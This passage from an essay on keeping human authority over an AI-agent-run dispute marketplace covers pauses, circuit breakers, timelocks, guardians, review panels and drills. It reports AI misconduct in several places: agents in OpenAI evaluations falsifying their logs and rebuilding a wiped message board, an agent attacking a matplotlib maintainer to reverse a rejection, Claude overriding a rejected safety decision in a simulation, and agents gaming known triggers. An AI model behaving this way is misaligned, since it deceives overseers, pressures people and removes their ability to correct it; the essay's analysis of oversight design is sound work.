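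Broad pauses close more of these routes, but they stop people who have done nothing wrong. In September 2026 an attacker spent $20,200 on tokens of Neutron, a blockchain in maintenance mode, and won a vote that gave control of $9.5 million in assets. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* describes how operators paused Neutron and then the larger Cosmos Hub network. This limited the theft to $1.8 million but closed Cosmos Hub to everyone for about 24 hours. In Elem and Talmon's 52 cases, pauses limited to certain accounts or functions were about as successful as broader ones and slightly faster. The marketplace should therefore be able to pause fines, refunds or new rules separately.

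### Stops that trigger automatically

Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall sharply. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. These *circuit breakers* halted the market four times in March 2020. The levels are known in advance, so nobody has to decide under pressure whether to halt trading.

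Preset levels can also provoke the panic they are meant to calm if they are too close to normal movements. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute trading halt at a 5% fall and a full stop at 7%. On the fourth day of trading, the market hit both levels and closed after less than half an hour. Investors may have rushed to sell before the halt locked them in. Regulators suspended the system that evening.

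Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had a $2 million limit on one of its accounts, but no software stopped trading when the account exceeded it. On 1 August 2012 a faulty software update made the firm send more than four million unintended orders in 45 minutes. The unwanted trades piled up in that account, and Knight lost about $460 million. In the roughly 90 minutes before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody treated them as an alarm. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the servers where it was working correctly, which increased the losses.

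People at Knight tried to diagnose the fault while the software was still trading. A stop should first cut off the software's ability to act, so that people can look for the cause afterwards. Knight was losing $10 million a minute, so even the half-hour response typical of blockchain key holders would have cost it $300 million.

The marketplace could use a circuit breaker for sudden faults. The agents decide about 208 disputes an hour. If buyers normally win half of them, the number they win in an hour would usually stay between about 90 and 118. Software could halt refunds whenever buyers had won more than 140 disputes in the past 60 minutes, which would almost never happen by chance. If a fault made the agents rule for every buyer, the count would reach 140 in about 21 minutes, after 72 rulings. A person might take two hours to respond, and the agents would make about 417 rulings in that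 time.

A fault that affected 1% of rulings would never trigger this breaker, because it would add only about one buyer victory an hour. Random audits are better at finding such faults. Agents that knew the trigger level could also stay just below it, so the company should keep some of its triggers secret, even though that gives up the predictability that stock exchanges value.

### Setting the marketplace's delays

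A single delay for every decision would be too long for some and too short for others. A useful minimum is the time the affected person needs to see the notice and respond, plus the time a guardian needs to act. A seller who has just been fined may be asleep for 8 hours, need 12 more to find a delivery receipt, and then wait 2 hours for a guardian to act. That takes 22 hours, so a 24-hour delay is reasonable.

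| Decision | Delay | What people can do in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Small refund | None | Nothing, but the company can reverse it later |
| Fine or suspension | 24 hours | The owner can object |
| Vetoable rule | Five working days | A reviewer can pause it |
| New model behind the agents | 14 days | Reviewers can test it on past disputes |
| Change to a guardian's powers | 30 days | Nothing changes unless people approve it |

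If 300 of the 5,000 daily rulings impose a fine or suspension, the timelock delays only those 300. If owners object to 5% of them, reviewers have 15 extra cases a day, or 35 hours of work a week. Some of those cases would otherwise have become appeals, which take longer. Suspensions that protect buyers from fraud could skip the delay but would get the same two-day human check as a seller's appeal.

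Delays can also depend on how many people object. Lido, a service that lets people earn income on their ether, has adopted a system called dual governance. Holders of its LDO token vote on changes, but the people whose ether is at stake hold a different token, stETH, which they can lock up to delay a decision they dislike. According to Lido's *Dual Governance 101*, locking 1% of all stETH adds five days to the waiting period, and the delay grows to a maximum of 45 days at 10%. The ordinary wait is four days, although Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance* gives it as three. If the dispute continues, the objectors can withdraw their ether in a "rage quit".

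The marketplace could similarly add a day to a rule's waiting period for each 1% of sellers who object, and let those sellers leave with their balances before the rule applies. This would direct the reviewers to unpopular rules without letting any small group block a rule. It would be less help to sellers who don't follow the body's rule-making, probably the majority. Even Lido's vote to adopt the system only narrowly reached the required turnout, according to The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power* (2025).

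### What a pause leaves behind

A pause is rarely neutral. If the marketplace stops all dispute decisions, a seller whom the agents suspended yesterday stays suspended, and a buyer's deadline for claiming a refund may pass. The charter should therefore set rules in advance for what happens during a pause. For example, ordinary sales could continue while disputed money stays in escrow and deadlines stop running. Suspensions could end after a week unless a person confirms them.

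A pause adds 5,000 undecided disputes a day, so 15,000 would be waiting after three days. The agents could decide them all within minutes of restarting, but the appeals would reach the reviewers all at once. If the agents instead decided an extra 1,000 disputes a day, they would clear the backlog in 15 days and give people time to check that the fault has gone.

A pause should also expire automatically. Otherwise, a guardian could keep the body closed indefinitely, which amounts to abolishing it. But if nothing else changes when the pause ends, the agents will resume with the same fault. One solution is to restart the body under the last rules and model that people approved. Lido combines expiry with a limit on use. One of its committees can pause certain functions long enough for token-holders to vote on a response, but it loses this power after using it once and can regain it only through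 a new vote.

The power to pause needs different treatment from the pause itself. Balancer had given its guardians a fixed period in which they could pause each group of trading pools. When thieves attacked in November 2025, that period had ended for some older pools, so nobody could stop the theft from them. The team did pause newer pools with the same flaw. Elem and Talmon recommend ending a pause power only after a project has passed set security tests. An agent body's behaviour may change with every new model, so there may never be a good time to end the power to pause it.

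Maker, which issued a digital dollar called Dai, had a more drastic stop. Its emergency shutdown was supposed to close the whole system, settle every loan and return users' collateral. Maker, now called Sky, has since removed it. Elem and Talmon say this was because someone could trigger it maliciously and unwinding everything would take enormous work. They also note that no major project has carried out a full shutdown by vote in a crisis. A stop that is too risky and laborious to use gives people authority in name only. The marketplace is more likely to use several small switches than one that closes the business.

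A freeze can also lead to a dispute over the frozen assets. In April 2026 Arbitrum's council froze 30,766 ether, worth about $70 million, stolen from a project called Kelp DAO. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) states that only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release it. The token-holders voted to do so in May with 90.96% support, but a court order already restricted the transfer, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). The order followed a claim by people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea. Their lawyer, Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, had served a restraining notice on the organisation by posting it on its forum. The council froze the ether in one night but could not control how long the owners would wait to get it back.

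### Whether guardians hold too much power

Many blockchain users object to guardians because they joined these systems to avoid depending on a small group. The council froze the Kelp ether by briefly changing Arbitrum's core software so that it could move the money without the thief's signature. Commenters on the council's announcement mostly welcomed the result, but some pointed out that the same method would work on anyone's money and that no published policy limited when the council could use it. The council used its powers again after the Binance theft, moving 8,425 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens on 30 October, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). Brooks's *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (2026) raised the same concern about that seizure. The token-holders, however, decide what happens next, and CoinLab's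 *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that a vote on giving the money to Binance has reached its required turnout.

A thief can also take over the guardians. In April 2026 an attacker gained the administrative powers of the Security Council at Drift, a trading service, and stole about $280 million, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). Four Pillars' *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* adds that the council needed only two of its five signatures to act and that its timelock was set to zero. If the council had only had the power to pause Drift, the attacker could have stopped the service but not emptied it. A one-day delay on changes of control would have given the other three members a chance to respond.

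Elem and Talmon offer a way to weigh these risks against speed. For a single kind of incident, their model comes to

expected cost = *S* + *p* × (*T* × *D* + *B*)

Here *S* is the ongoing loss from giving somebody emergency power, even if nobody uses it. *p* is the chance of an incident, *T* is the time needed to stop it, *D* is the damage per hour, and *B* is the disruption from stopping it.

Suppose a fault sends all the disputed money in the marketplace to the wrong side. At 5,000 disputes a day worth $60 each, *D* is $12,500 an hour. A single guardian who takes 30 minutes to act would limit the loss to $6,250, a committee that takes 90 minutes would limit it to $18,750, and a three-day vote would let it reach $900,000. The committee is worth having, but replacing it with a single guardian would save only $12,500 more per incident. With one incident a year, that saving is less than the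 $20,000 expected annual cost of even a 1% chance that a lone guardian would cause $2 million of harm. Elem and Talmon warn that nobody can estimate the standing cost with much confidence, so the model is more useful for comparisons like this than for exact budgets.

The objection is weaker inside a company, because the marketplace's owner can already close it. The bigger danger there is that managers will pressure the guardians. They might want a pause to block a run of rulings against the company, or want to keep a faulty body open during the busiest sales week. Either would be harder if guardians had to publish a reason for each pause within a day and the company could not dismiss them for it.

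Coercion from outside is harder to prevent. A guardian who can freeze money will attract court orders and threats, and can't always refuse them. Some of this coercion is desirable, since a court should be able to stop an agent body from breaking the law. Spreading the keys among people in different places helps protect against criminals, as does giving no one the power to send frozen money anywhere except back to escrow.

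Even guardians who can only pause and cancel rules can come close to making the rules themselves, because by cancelling every rule they dislike, they can force the agents to propose only what they want. Specialists have not settled how emergency governance should work. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a research programme for another large blockchain, lists as open questions how to limit and revoke emergency powers and how to review their use afterwards. The marketplace could start by sending any rule that guardians cancel to the reviewers, who would decide within five working days whether the cancellation stands. The guardians should not be able to pause that review or cancel a decision to replace them.

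## Choosing the people with the final say and testing their power

If the company can dismiss a guardian for pausing the agent body in its busiest week, the guardian will probably leave it running. The reviewers and the appeal panel face the same pressure if the company hires and pays them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026), which is mainly about companies that develop AI, distinguishes institutional control from technical control, which is the ability to monitor, restrict or stop a system. Institutional control is close to final human authority, and it explicitly requires independence.

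### What the office requires

Office holders need to be able to read logs, complaints and draft rules without asking the agents or their managers. They also need both legal and technical power. The charter should bind the company to their orders, and they should hold the keys needed to carry those orders out. A reviewer who has to ask an engineer to reverse a ruling shares the power with that engineer, who may report to a manager who likes the ruling.

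A supervisor's independence is fairly easy to check because most of it is set out in contracts. At NASA, a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software that could endanger astronauts. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also ask who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. Arthur Andersen earned millions from Enron while approving its accounts, and both firms collapsed. The US aviation regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people.

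Office holders also need working hours to review a decision before its effects become permanent, and enough knowledge of the trade to see when a plausible ruling is wrong. They need protection when they refuse, so the company shouldn't tie their pay or promotion to whether a decision goes through. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes vetoes over military uses of AI research, with rules against retaliation and triggers fixed in advance. A reviewer who can point to a trigger has to explain less than one who relies on personal judgement.

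If information, power, independence, time, competence or protection is missing, the other five can be useless. If each is in place 90% of the time, and they fail independently, all six are in place only 53% of the time.

### What a credible answer contains

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who inside an organisation can say no and who answers for saying yes, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. They accept an answer only if it contains a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and either a stop that people have used or tested under independent observation or an honest statement that nobody has used or tested the stop.

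The marketplace company might answer by naming its head of review and reporting that this person has been able to pause fines since 3 March, has considered 412 challenges and changed 37 decisions, and paused the body once in an observed test. The 37 changed decisions are probably the most informative part. The number of pauses is harder to interpret, because frequent pauses may mean vigilant supervision or poor work at an earlier stage.

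The test takes few resources, and a company can start without waiting for others by publishing its own answers. The test is better at showing that authority is missing than at proving that it is real. A company could name a person, give a date, report hundreds of challenges and stage an easy test, even though everyone inside knew that a serious refusal would end that person's career.

The paper does not show that its measures work, as its authors acknowledge. Its main evidence is a list of fifty older mechanisms, such as the Roman tribunes' veto and the product recall. The authors chose the examples themselves and did not compare similar institutions with and without such mechanisms. One example is the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood until the Church stripped the office of its power in 1983. John Paul II then canonised more saints than any earlier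 pope, but the same reform also simplified other parts of the procedure, so the loss of the devil's advocate may explain only part of the increase. Three of the four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the paper's conclusions.

### Who should hold the office

Every candidate has a reason to use the power badly.

| Candidate | Main advantage | Conflict of interest | Partial remedy |
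|---|---|---|---|
| The company running the body | Can act within minutes | Saves money when disputes close quickly, and may keep the fines | Staff it cannot dismiss for refusing |
| The agents' owners | Know the trade and bear the losses | Would make rules for their competitors | Choose members by lot and bar them from rivals' cases |
| Other affected people | Notice harms that members ignore | Bear little of the cost of a refusal | Limit their veto to listed harms, with an appeal |
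| An outside regulator | Has legal force and separate funding | Depends on the company for information and perhaps future jobs | A waiting period before taking such jobs |
| A mixed panel | No single interest controls it | Members may trade votes or assume that someone else has checked | One named member answers for each decision |

Sahoo and colleagues argue most strongly for giving affected people a vote. They want communities living under surveillance systems to have binding votes equal to those of technical experts, because a community that can only give advice is easy to ignore. Some people in the marketplace face a milder version of this problem, such as customers whose data is held by sellers. But somebody has to decide who speaks for those customers, and a well-organised group could capture the seat. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call for studies of real vetoes.

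Their appendix also models how responsibility declines as more people share it. With *n* participants, each with a probability *α* of coordinating, the enforceable share of responsibility is *α*<sup>*n*−1</sup> / *n*. For six participants and *α* = 0.95, that is about 13%. A binding veto raises the share to 100% by assumption. The numbers were chosen rather than measured, but the formula illustrates why a mixed panel needs one person to answer for each decision.

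An outside regulator avoids the problem of who pays, but may still hesitate to use its powers. The Swiss regulator FINMA used many of its broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years, but it never used the strongest ones, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want supervisors to record their decisions not to act, so that others can review those decisions too.

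A mixed panel is probably the best choice for the marketplace's lasting decisions, while the reviewers handle daily work. The company could pick two sellers and two buyers by lot, and an outside body could appoint three more people, making seven voting members. No group would have the four votes needed for a majority. The company could send a non-voting adviser, and members would stand aside from cases involving their own business, as members of AgentCity's override panel do.

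The outside body should also control dismissals, including those of reviewers and guardians, and allow them only for stated misconduct or incompetence. Single three-year terms would remove members' incentive to please whoever decides on reappointment. The company should fix the panel's budget for the whole term, because a fee per dispute would give members a reason to welcome disputes.

### How people lose control without anyone breaking a rule

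Even a well-chosen panel can decide very little. One cause is *agenda control*, the power to choose which options other people vote on. Suppose the reviewers think sellers should have ten days to contest a refund, and the current rule gives them two. If reviewers prefer whichever option is closer to ten, they will accept any proposal from three to 17 days over keeping the current rule. Agents that favour short deadlines can therefore get three days by proposing it, and agents that favour long ones can get 17, even though the reviewers choose freely each time.

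Rejecting the proposal doesn't solve this, because it leaves the two-day deadline in force. Reviewers need the power to order a draft and put it to a decision themselves, in this case a rule with a ten-day deadline. They should also see which alternatives the agents considered and dropped. To find problems the agents never raise, the panel could reserve a few hours a week for subjects that people choose.

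People can have all the powers they need and still be misled by summaries. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, no instrument directly showed operators the level of cooling water in a crucial tank. They relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off pumps that the reactor needed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) notes that they made the wrong decisions because they had incorrect information. A reviewer who reads only an agent's summary of a rule similarly relies on indirect information.

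Taking facts from the logs helps only if the agents can't alter the logs. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's evaluations falsified their own activity logs. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the system that watches an agent to write its log. But even an accurate summary can leave out an important clause. The marketplace's reviewers already plan to read 30 rules a week in full, so they could read each rule's summary first and note any omission that changed their decision. If they find such omissions in the summaries of more than one or two rules, they should stop relying on the summaries until the company has fixed them.

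The agents may also become the only ones who understand the rules. At its cap of 5,200 rules, the rulebook contains about 13.5 million pairs of rules that might conflict, which is too many for a person to search but not for agents. Every quarter, two reviewers could take 50 past disputes and predict the outcomes from the written rules alone. If their predictions match the agents' rulings in fewer than, say, 40 disputes, either the rulebook is too obscure or the agents aren't following it. The body should then adopt no new rules until people find out which is true.

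Staff turnover makes this worse. An agent keeps its instruction after the person who wrote it has left, but nobody may remember what the instruction was for. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved, though they describe the survey as rough and it was run for a vendor of control tools. They recommend a register that gives every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose in the owner's words, the minimum permissions it needs and an expiry date.

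The slowest loss is the loss of human skill. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot stopped working. One of the pilots raised the nose, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. According to Elish, the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours on aircraft where pilots monitor systems more than they fly. Loss of skill may be a main reason they failed to recover, although alarms and confusing controls contributed. Although automation has made flying much safer overall, as Elish notes, the danger is concentrated in the rare moments when people have to take over.

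The marketplace's reviewers could keep their skills by deciding some disputes from the original documents, before any agent has ruled. If each of the ten decided three a week at 40 minutes each, together they would spend 20 hours a week on this, or about 7% of their time. The cases should include rare kinds, since easy ones give little practice. New reviewers need more of this work than experienced ones because they may never have decided disputes without agents.

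### When a person takes the blame without having control

Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where a person takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

After Three Mile Island, the press blamed human error. It later emerged that a filter had been causing trouble for weeks and that managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down and may have been watching a video. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors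 never charged Uber. The driver was partly to blame, but so were the people who assigned someone to watch a car that rarely needed help.

The law can create the same mismatch between responsibility and control. A US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and [...] the final authority as to" the operation of an aircraft, even though software controls most of a typical flight. A charter that gave the marketplace's reviewers final authority in similar words would make them responsible for 35,000 rulings a week, nearly all of which they would never see.

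Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses while its display showed technicians that it had delivered no dose. By the time the press reported this, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones are more likely when an accident gets immediate publicity and the operator seems to have been able to prevent it. A reviewer's recorded approval would make it seem that the reviewer could have prevented the accident. Elish studied how the public and the press assign blame, mostly in the US, and did not examine legal liability. A few well-known accidents can't show how often the problem occurs.

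These cases show a risk in putting a person's name on every decision, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend. A name helps in finding out what happened, but it can shift blame away from managers, as Green warned. To be fair, liability would have to fall on whoever had control. If a bad ruling costs a seller $900, the company should pay first, because it chose the agents, set the reviewers' workload and earns money from the marketplace. It could then seek a contribution from the model's developer if a hidden fault in the model caused the mistake.

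A reviewer should be personally liable only for dishonest or reckless conduct, and only if the reviewer had the relevant facts, enough time, the power to stop the ruling and no reason to fear using it. The company should have to prove this, since it keeps the records. Reviewers also need a way to mark a case "not reviewed" when they run out of time, because if they can only approve or reject it, a problem caused by the company's shortage of staff will look like the reviewer's mistake.

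Removing all personal consequences would go too far, because a named person with nothing at stake is accountable in name only. Too much liability is also harmful, because it makes people overly cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients, and a reviewer penalized for every wrong approval would likewise refuse anything doubtful. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge reviewers on whether they considered the evidence and answered any warnings, rather than on whether the decision turned out well.

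### Running a drill

An untested power may fail for ordinary reasons, such as an expired password. The company should therefore test all the main powers on the real system, with an outsider choosing the date and watching. To limit the harm, it could confine most tests to one category of goods and compensate anyone who loses money.

| Exercise | What to time | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
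| Reject a rule | From the reviewer's order until no agent applies the rule | An agent applies it an hour later, or the body readopts it under another name |
| Reverse a ruling | From the seller's objection until everything is restored | The money comes back but a suspension or lower ranking remains |
| Pause the body | From the first alert until the last binding act | It takes more than 30 minutes, or a scheduled fine still goes out |
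| Run essential services without it | From the pause until a person decides the first urgent case | Urgent cases wait more than two days, or staff need the agents to find the files |

Testers should measure the time taken to pause the system from the first sign of trouble, because the order to stop may come late. Suppose an alert goes unread for 50 minutes, a guardian spends 25 minutes looking for someone to authorise the pause, and the software takes 90 seconds to carry it out. The total is more than 76 minutes, and faster software would hardly reduce it. Recording the three stages separately shows the company which delays to fix.

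Running essential services is the hardest exercise. Ten reviewers cannot replace agents that decide 5,000 disputes a day, so the company has to choose in advance which cases can't wait. If there are 60 such cases a day, mostly suspensions and large payments, and each takes 40 minutes without the agents' help, they would take 280 of the reviewers' 300 hours a week. Money in the other disputes would stay in escrow. A two-day drill would show whether the estimate of 60 is realistic and whether the reviewers can still do the work.

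Some drills should take place at night, or with the most experienced guardian absent. Passing a few drills is only weak evidence of reliability. If the company runs one a month and all 12 in a year succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at a 95% confidence level. Failed drills are useful, and if managers punish staff for them, staff will soon make the drills easier.

Drills also can't show that a guardian would defy a manager when real money was at stake. A record of real refusals, including what happened to the decisions and to the people who refused, is better evidence.

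### Why shutdown rules for models do not settle who gives the order

A pause could also fail if the agents resist it, and developers are writing rules against such resistance. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models prioritizes not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic's rules forbid the models from resisting shutdown.

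Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. The 37-page draft is for models developed from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). The models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Rosenbacke and colleagues list further bans on expanding a task without authorisation, adopting new goals and hiding reasoning from human auditors. Microsoft invited six weeks of public comment before using the code in training.

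Such rules make a drill more likely to succeed, if training makes the models follow them. But a model that accepts every shutdown order will also accept one from a self-interested manager or a thief with a stolen key. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the ban on resisting shutdown the right rule for the machine, and ask who holds the switch, who decides to use it and who is accountable if it isn't used.

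In the marketplace, several parties could have a good claim to give the agents orders. The panel might pause fines while the company's chief executive orders the agents to keep issuing them, a court freezes one seller's money, and the developer wants to withdraw the model. A duty to accept correction doesn't settle whose correction comes first.

An institution run by agents may also fail to follow a person's orders even when each agent obeys. If a person stops one agent, the software may assign its work to another, and fines already scheduled may still go out. After OpenAI wiped a message board that its agents had been using without permission, the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting.

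The charter has to list who may give each order, and the software has to verify that each order comes from someone authorized to give it. When orders conflict, the marketplace could follow the one that halts more activity until the panel decides which should stand. The panel would have two days to decide. Court orders would bind the panel too. Any one guardian could stop fines, but restarting them would take two people, at least one of them not employed by the company.

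## Deciding whether human authority is worth its cost

Fifteen reviewers, a panel, guardians on call and monthly drills are expensive. If the marketplace's agents rarely make mistakes, its managers will reasonably ask what they get for the money and whether less oversight would be enough.

### The case for keeping it

Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, even when they check one another's work. A person who reads the case afresh may at least make different mistakes.

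The agents may also have bad aims. Anthropic (2026) used simulations to test models from six developers for seriously misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the people in charge want. It also describes a real case in which an agent submitted code to the software project matplotlib. When the maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to try to make him reverse the decision. A reviewer who vetoes agents' rules does much the same job as that maintainer.

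People can also reopen a case that a system has closed. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) recounts how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. Nobody found the mistake until one person made the effort to investigate. Taylor also needed somebody who could answer for the mistake, which an AI agent cannot do because it has no job or savings to lose.

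Legitimacy is harder to measure, and preserving it can lead to much worse results. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes, because residents wanted people to choose where to dig. The people who took over found far fewer bad pipes. The residents had to live with the results and did not accept the tool's role in the process, so the city's decision was clearly a mistake only if nothing matters except the number of pipes found. Teslo (2026) goes further in *Handing over humanity*, objecting that rule by even a benevolent AI would leave little room for human self-determination.

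Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a reason to worry even if no agent misbehaves. They argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate. AI that does the work removes that need. It also makes steering harder, because people with no economic role have less to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil, which depend less on their citizens and respond to them less. Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant.

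*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts like this assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They also concern whole societies, and a single marketplace that sellers can leave doesn't threaten anyone's sovereignty. The argument applies to the marketplace mainly as one of many institutions, because if every marketplace, employer and benefits office makes the same sensible-looking choice, sellers will have nowhere else to go.

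### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq examines whether people have a right to a human decision when a government grants them a benefit or uses force against them. Some human involvement is unavoidable, since people design and train the software. A right to a human decision must therefore mean that a person considers the case after the software has decided it. Huq finds no justification for such a right that works in general.

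Accuracy does not justify a general right to a human decision. American law promises a procedure with an acceptable error rate, not a correct result every time, and software often makes fewer errors than people on tasks that suit it. Huq also does not think the wish to take part and give reasons can support such a right. Human officials generalise about people too, so the common complaint that software judges people by group statistics applies to them as well. Huq shares the worry that automation gives more power to organisations that already have plenty, but a right that scattered individuals must assert against those organisations is a poor remedy.

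Huq would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which means at least sound training data and performance that meets industry standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* adds that the public now prefers human decisions but may eventually call for AI decisions instead.

Huq's argument applies to only part of an agent body's work. It concerns software that makes predictions, and Huq thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element. Judging whether a seller behaved fairly is such a decision, and so is setting almost any rule about penalties. Language models can now discuss ethical questions fluently, which Huq did not foresee in 2020, but that doesn't show they answer them well. Huq also accepts that a liberal democracy benefits from having a way to second-guess and revise official decisions. This doesn't require a human to decide each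 case, so someone can accept Huq's whole argument and still want people to have the final say over the institution.

### When a human reviewer makes decisions worse

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) provide the best-known evidence against human review in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and compared the results using *g*, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

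People and AI working together outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used AI with 73% accuracy on several tasks. People recognised fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

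Those studies mostly predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for newer systems, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Although results varied widely between experiments, and people checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, this largely new set of studies produced the same pattern as the earlier ones.

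This evidence is relevant to the marketplace because a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as a reviewer does, in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis. Reviewers may also help least when the AI is wrong, which is when they are most needed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points where the AI was right, but by only five points where it was wrong, and that smaller gain could be chance. Wrong AI advice can mislead experts too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms.

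When the AI is better than the person, combining the two loses performance relative to the AI alone. In the hotel task, people with the AI did four points worse than the AI alone and 14 points better than people without it. Some critics read too much into this loss. *Humanwashing* (2026), for example, suggests that it means improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. The experiments also mostly measure average performance, which is weak evidence of a reviewer's chance of stopping a rare disaster.

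The design of the review could explain part of the loss. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although other differences between the experiments might account for this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that most gave people little chance to learn how reliable the AI was. Explanations from the AI were associated with better joint results when people were also told the correct answer afterwards, and with worse results when they weren't. Planted faults would give the marketplace's reviewers that kind of feedback.

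### Delay, competition and abuse

Review takes time, so an institution that wants to save time may keep the reviewer's signature and cut the review. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to use AI to cut the time for rulings on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes, which would help claimants who have no wages. A human referee would check each recommendation. A referee who agreed would only have to sign it, while one who disagreed would have to revise the document, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy. The state could truthfully say that a person had approved every ruling, which is the kind of false reassurance Green warned about.

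Competition also discourages human oversight. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict oversight to fall behind those that give AI more control. How far they fall behind depends on how much oversight they keep. At $100 an hour, 300 hours of review a week costs $1.56 million a year, or 86 cents for each of the marketplace's 1.82 million disputes. Reviewing every rule and dispute would cost about $61 million, or $34 per dispute, for disputes worth only $60 on average. A rival without reviewers could easily undercut a company that paid $34 per dispute, but 86 cents is unlikely to decide where sellers trade. Delays from review might matter more to them.

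People can also abuse the final say. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that over the next decade control is more likely to pass to a few companies and governments than to an AI. Obedient agents would make it easier for those few to misuse that control. Kulveit and colleagues note that soldiers and officials can question or refuse an order, while well-controlled AI systems would not challenge authority out of personal conviction. A company that uses agents instead of 389 human reviewers also loses people who might have refused to cheat a seller or told a journalist about it.

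Giving agents a conscience has drawbacks too. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Anthropic's Claude reported that a new model seemed to have failed a safety test. A fictional version of the company's chief executive reviewed the evidence and rejected the concern. Claude then helped an employee challenge the decision and coached her on whistleblowing. Anthropic called this misaligned, although many people would admire a human colleague who did it. An agent willing to defy a bad order may also defy a good one it has misunderstood, so a mixed panel is a safer check on bad orders.

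### Three questions that people often merge

People arguing about human control often treat three questions as one: who decides individual cases better, who should be able to change the rules, and who should be able to end the arrangement. The experiments on people and AI test only who decides individual cases better.

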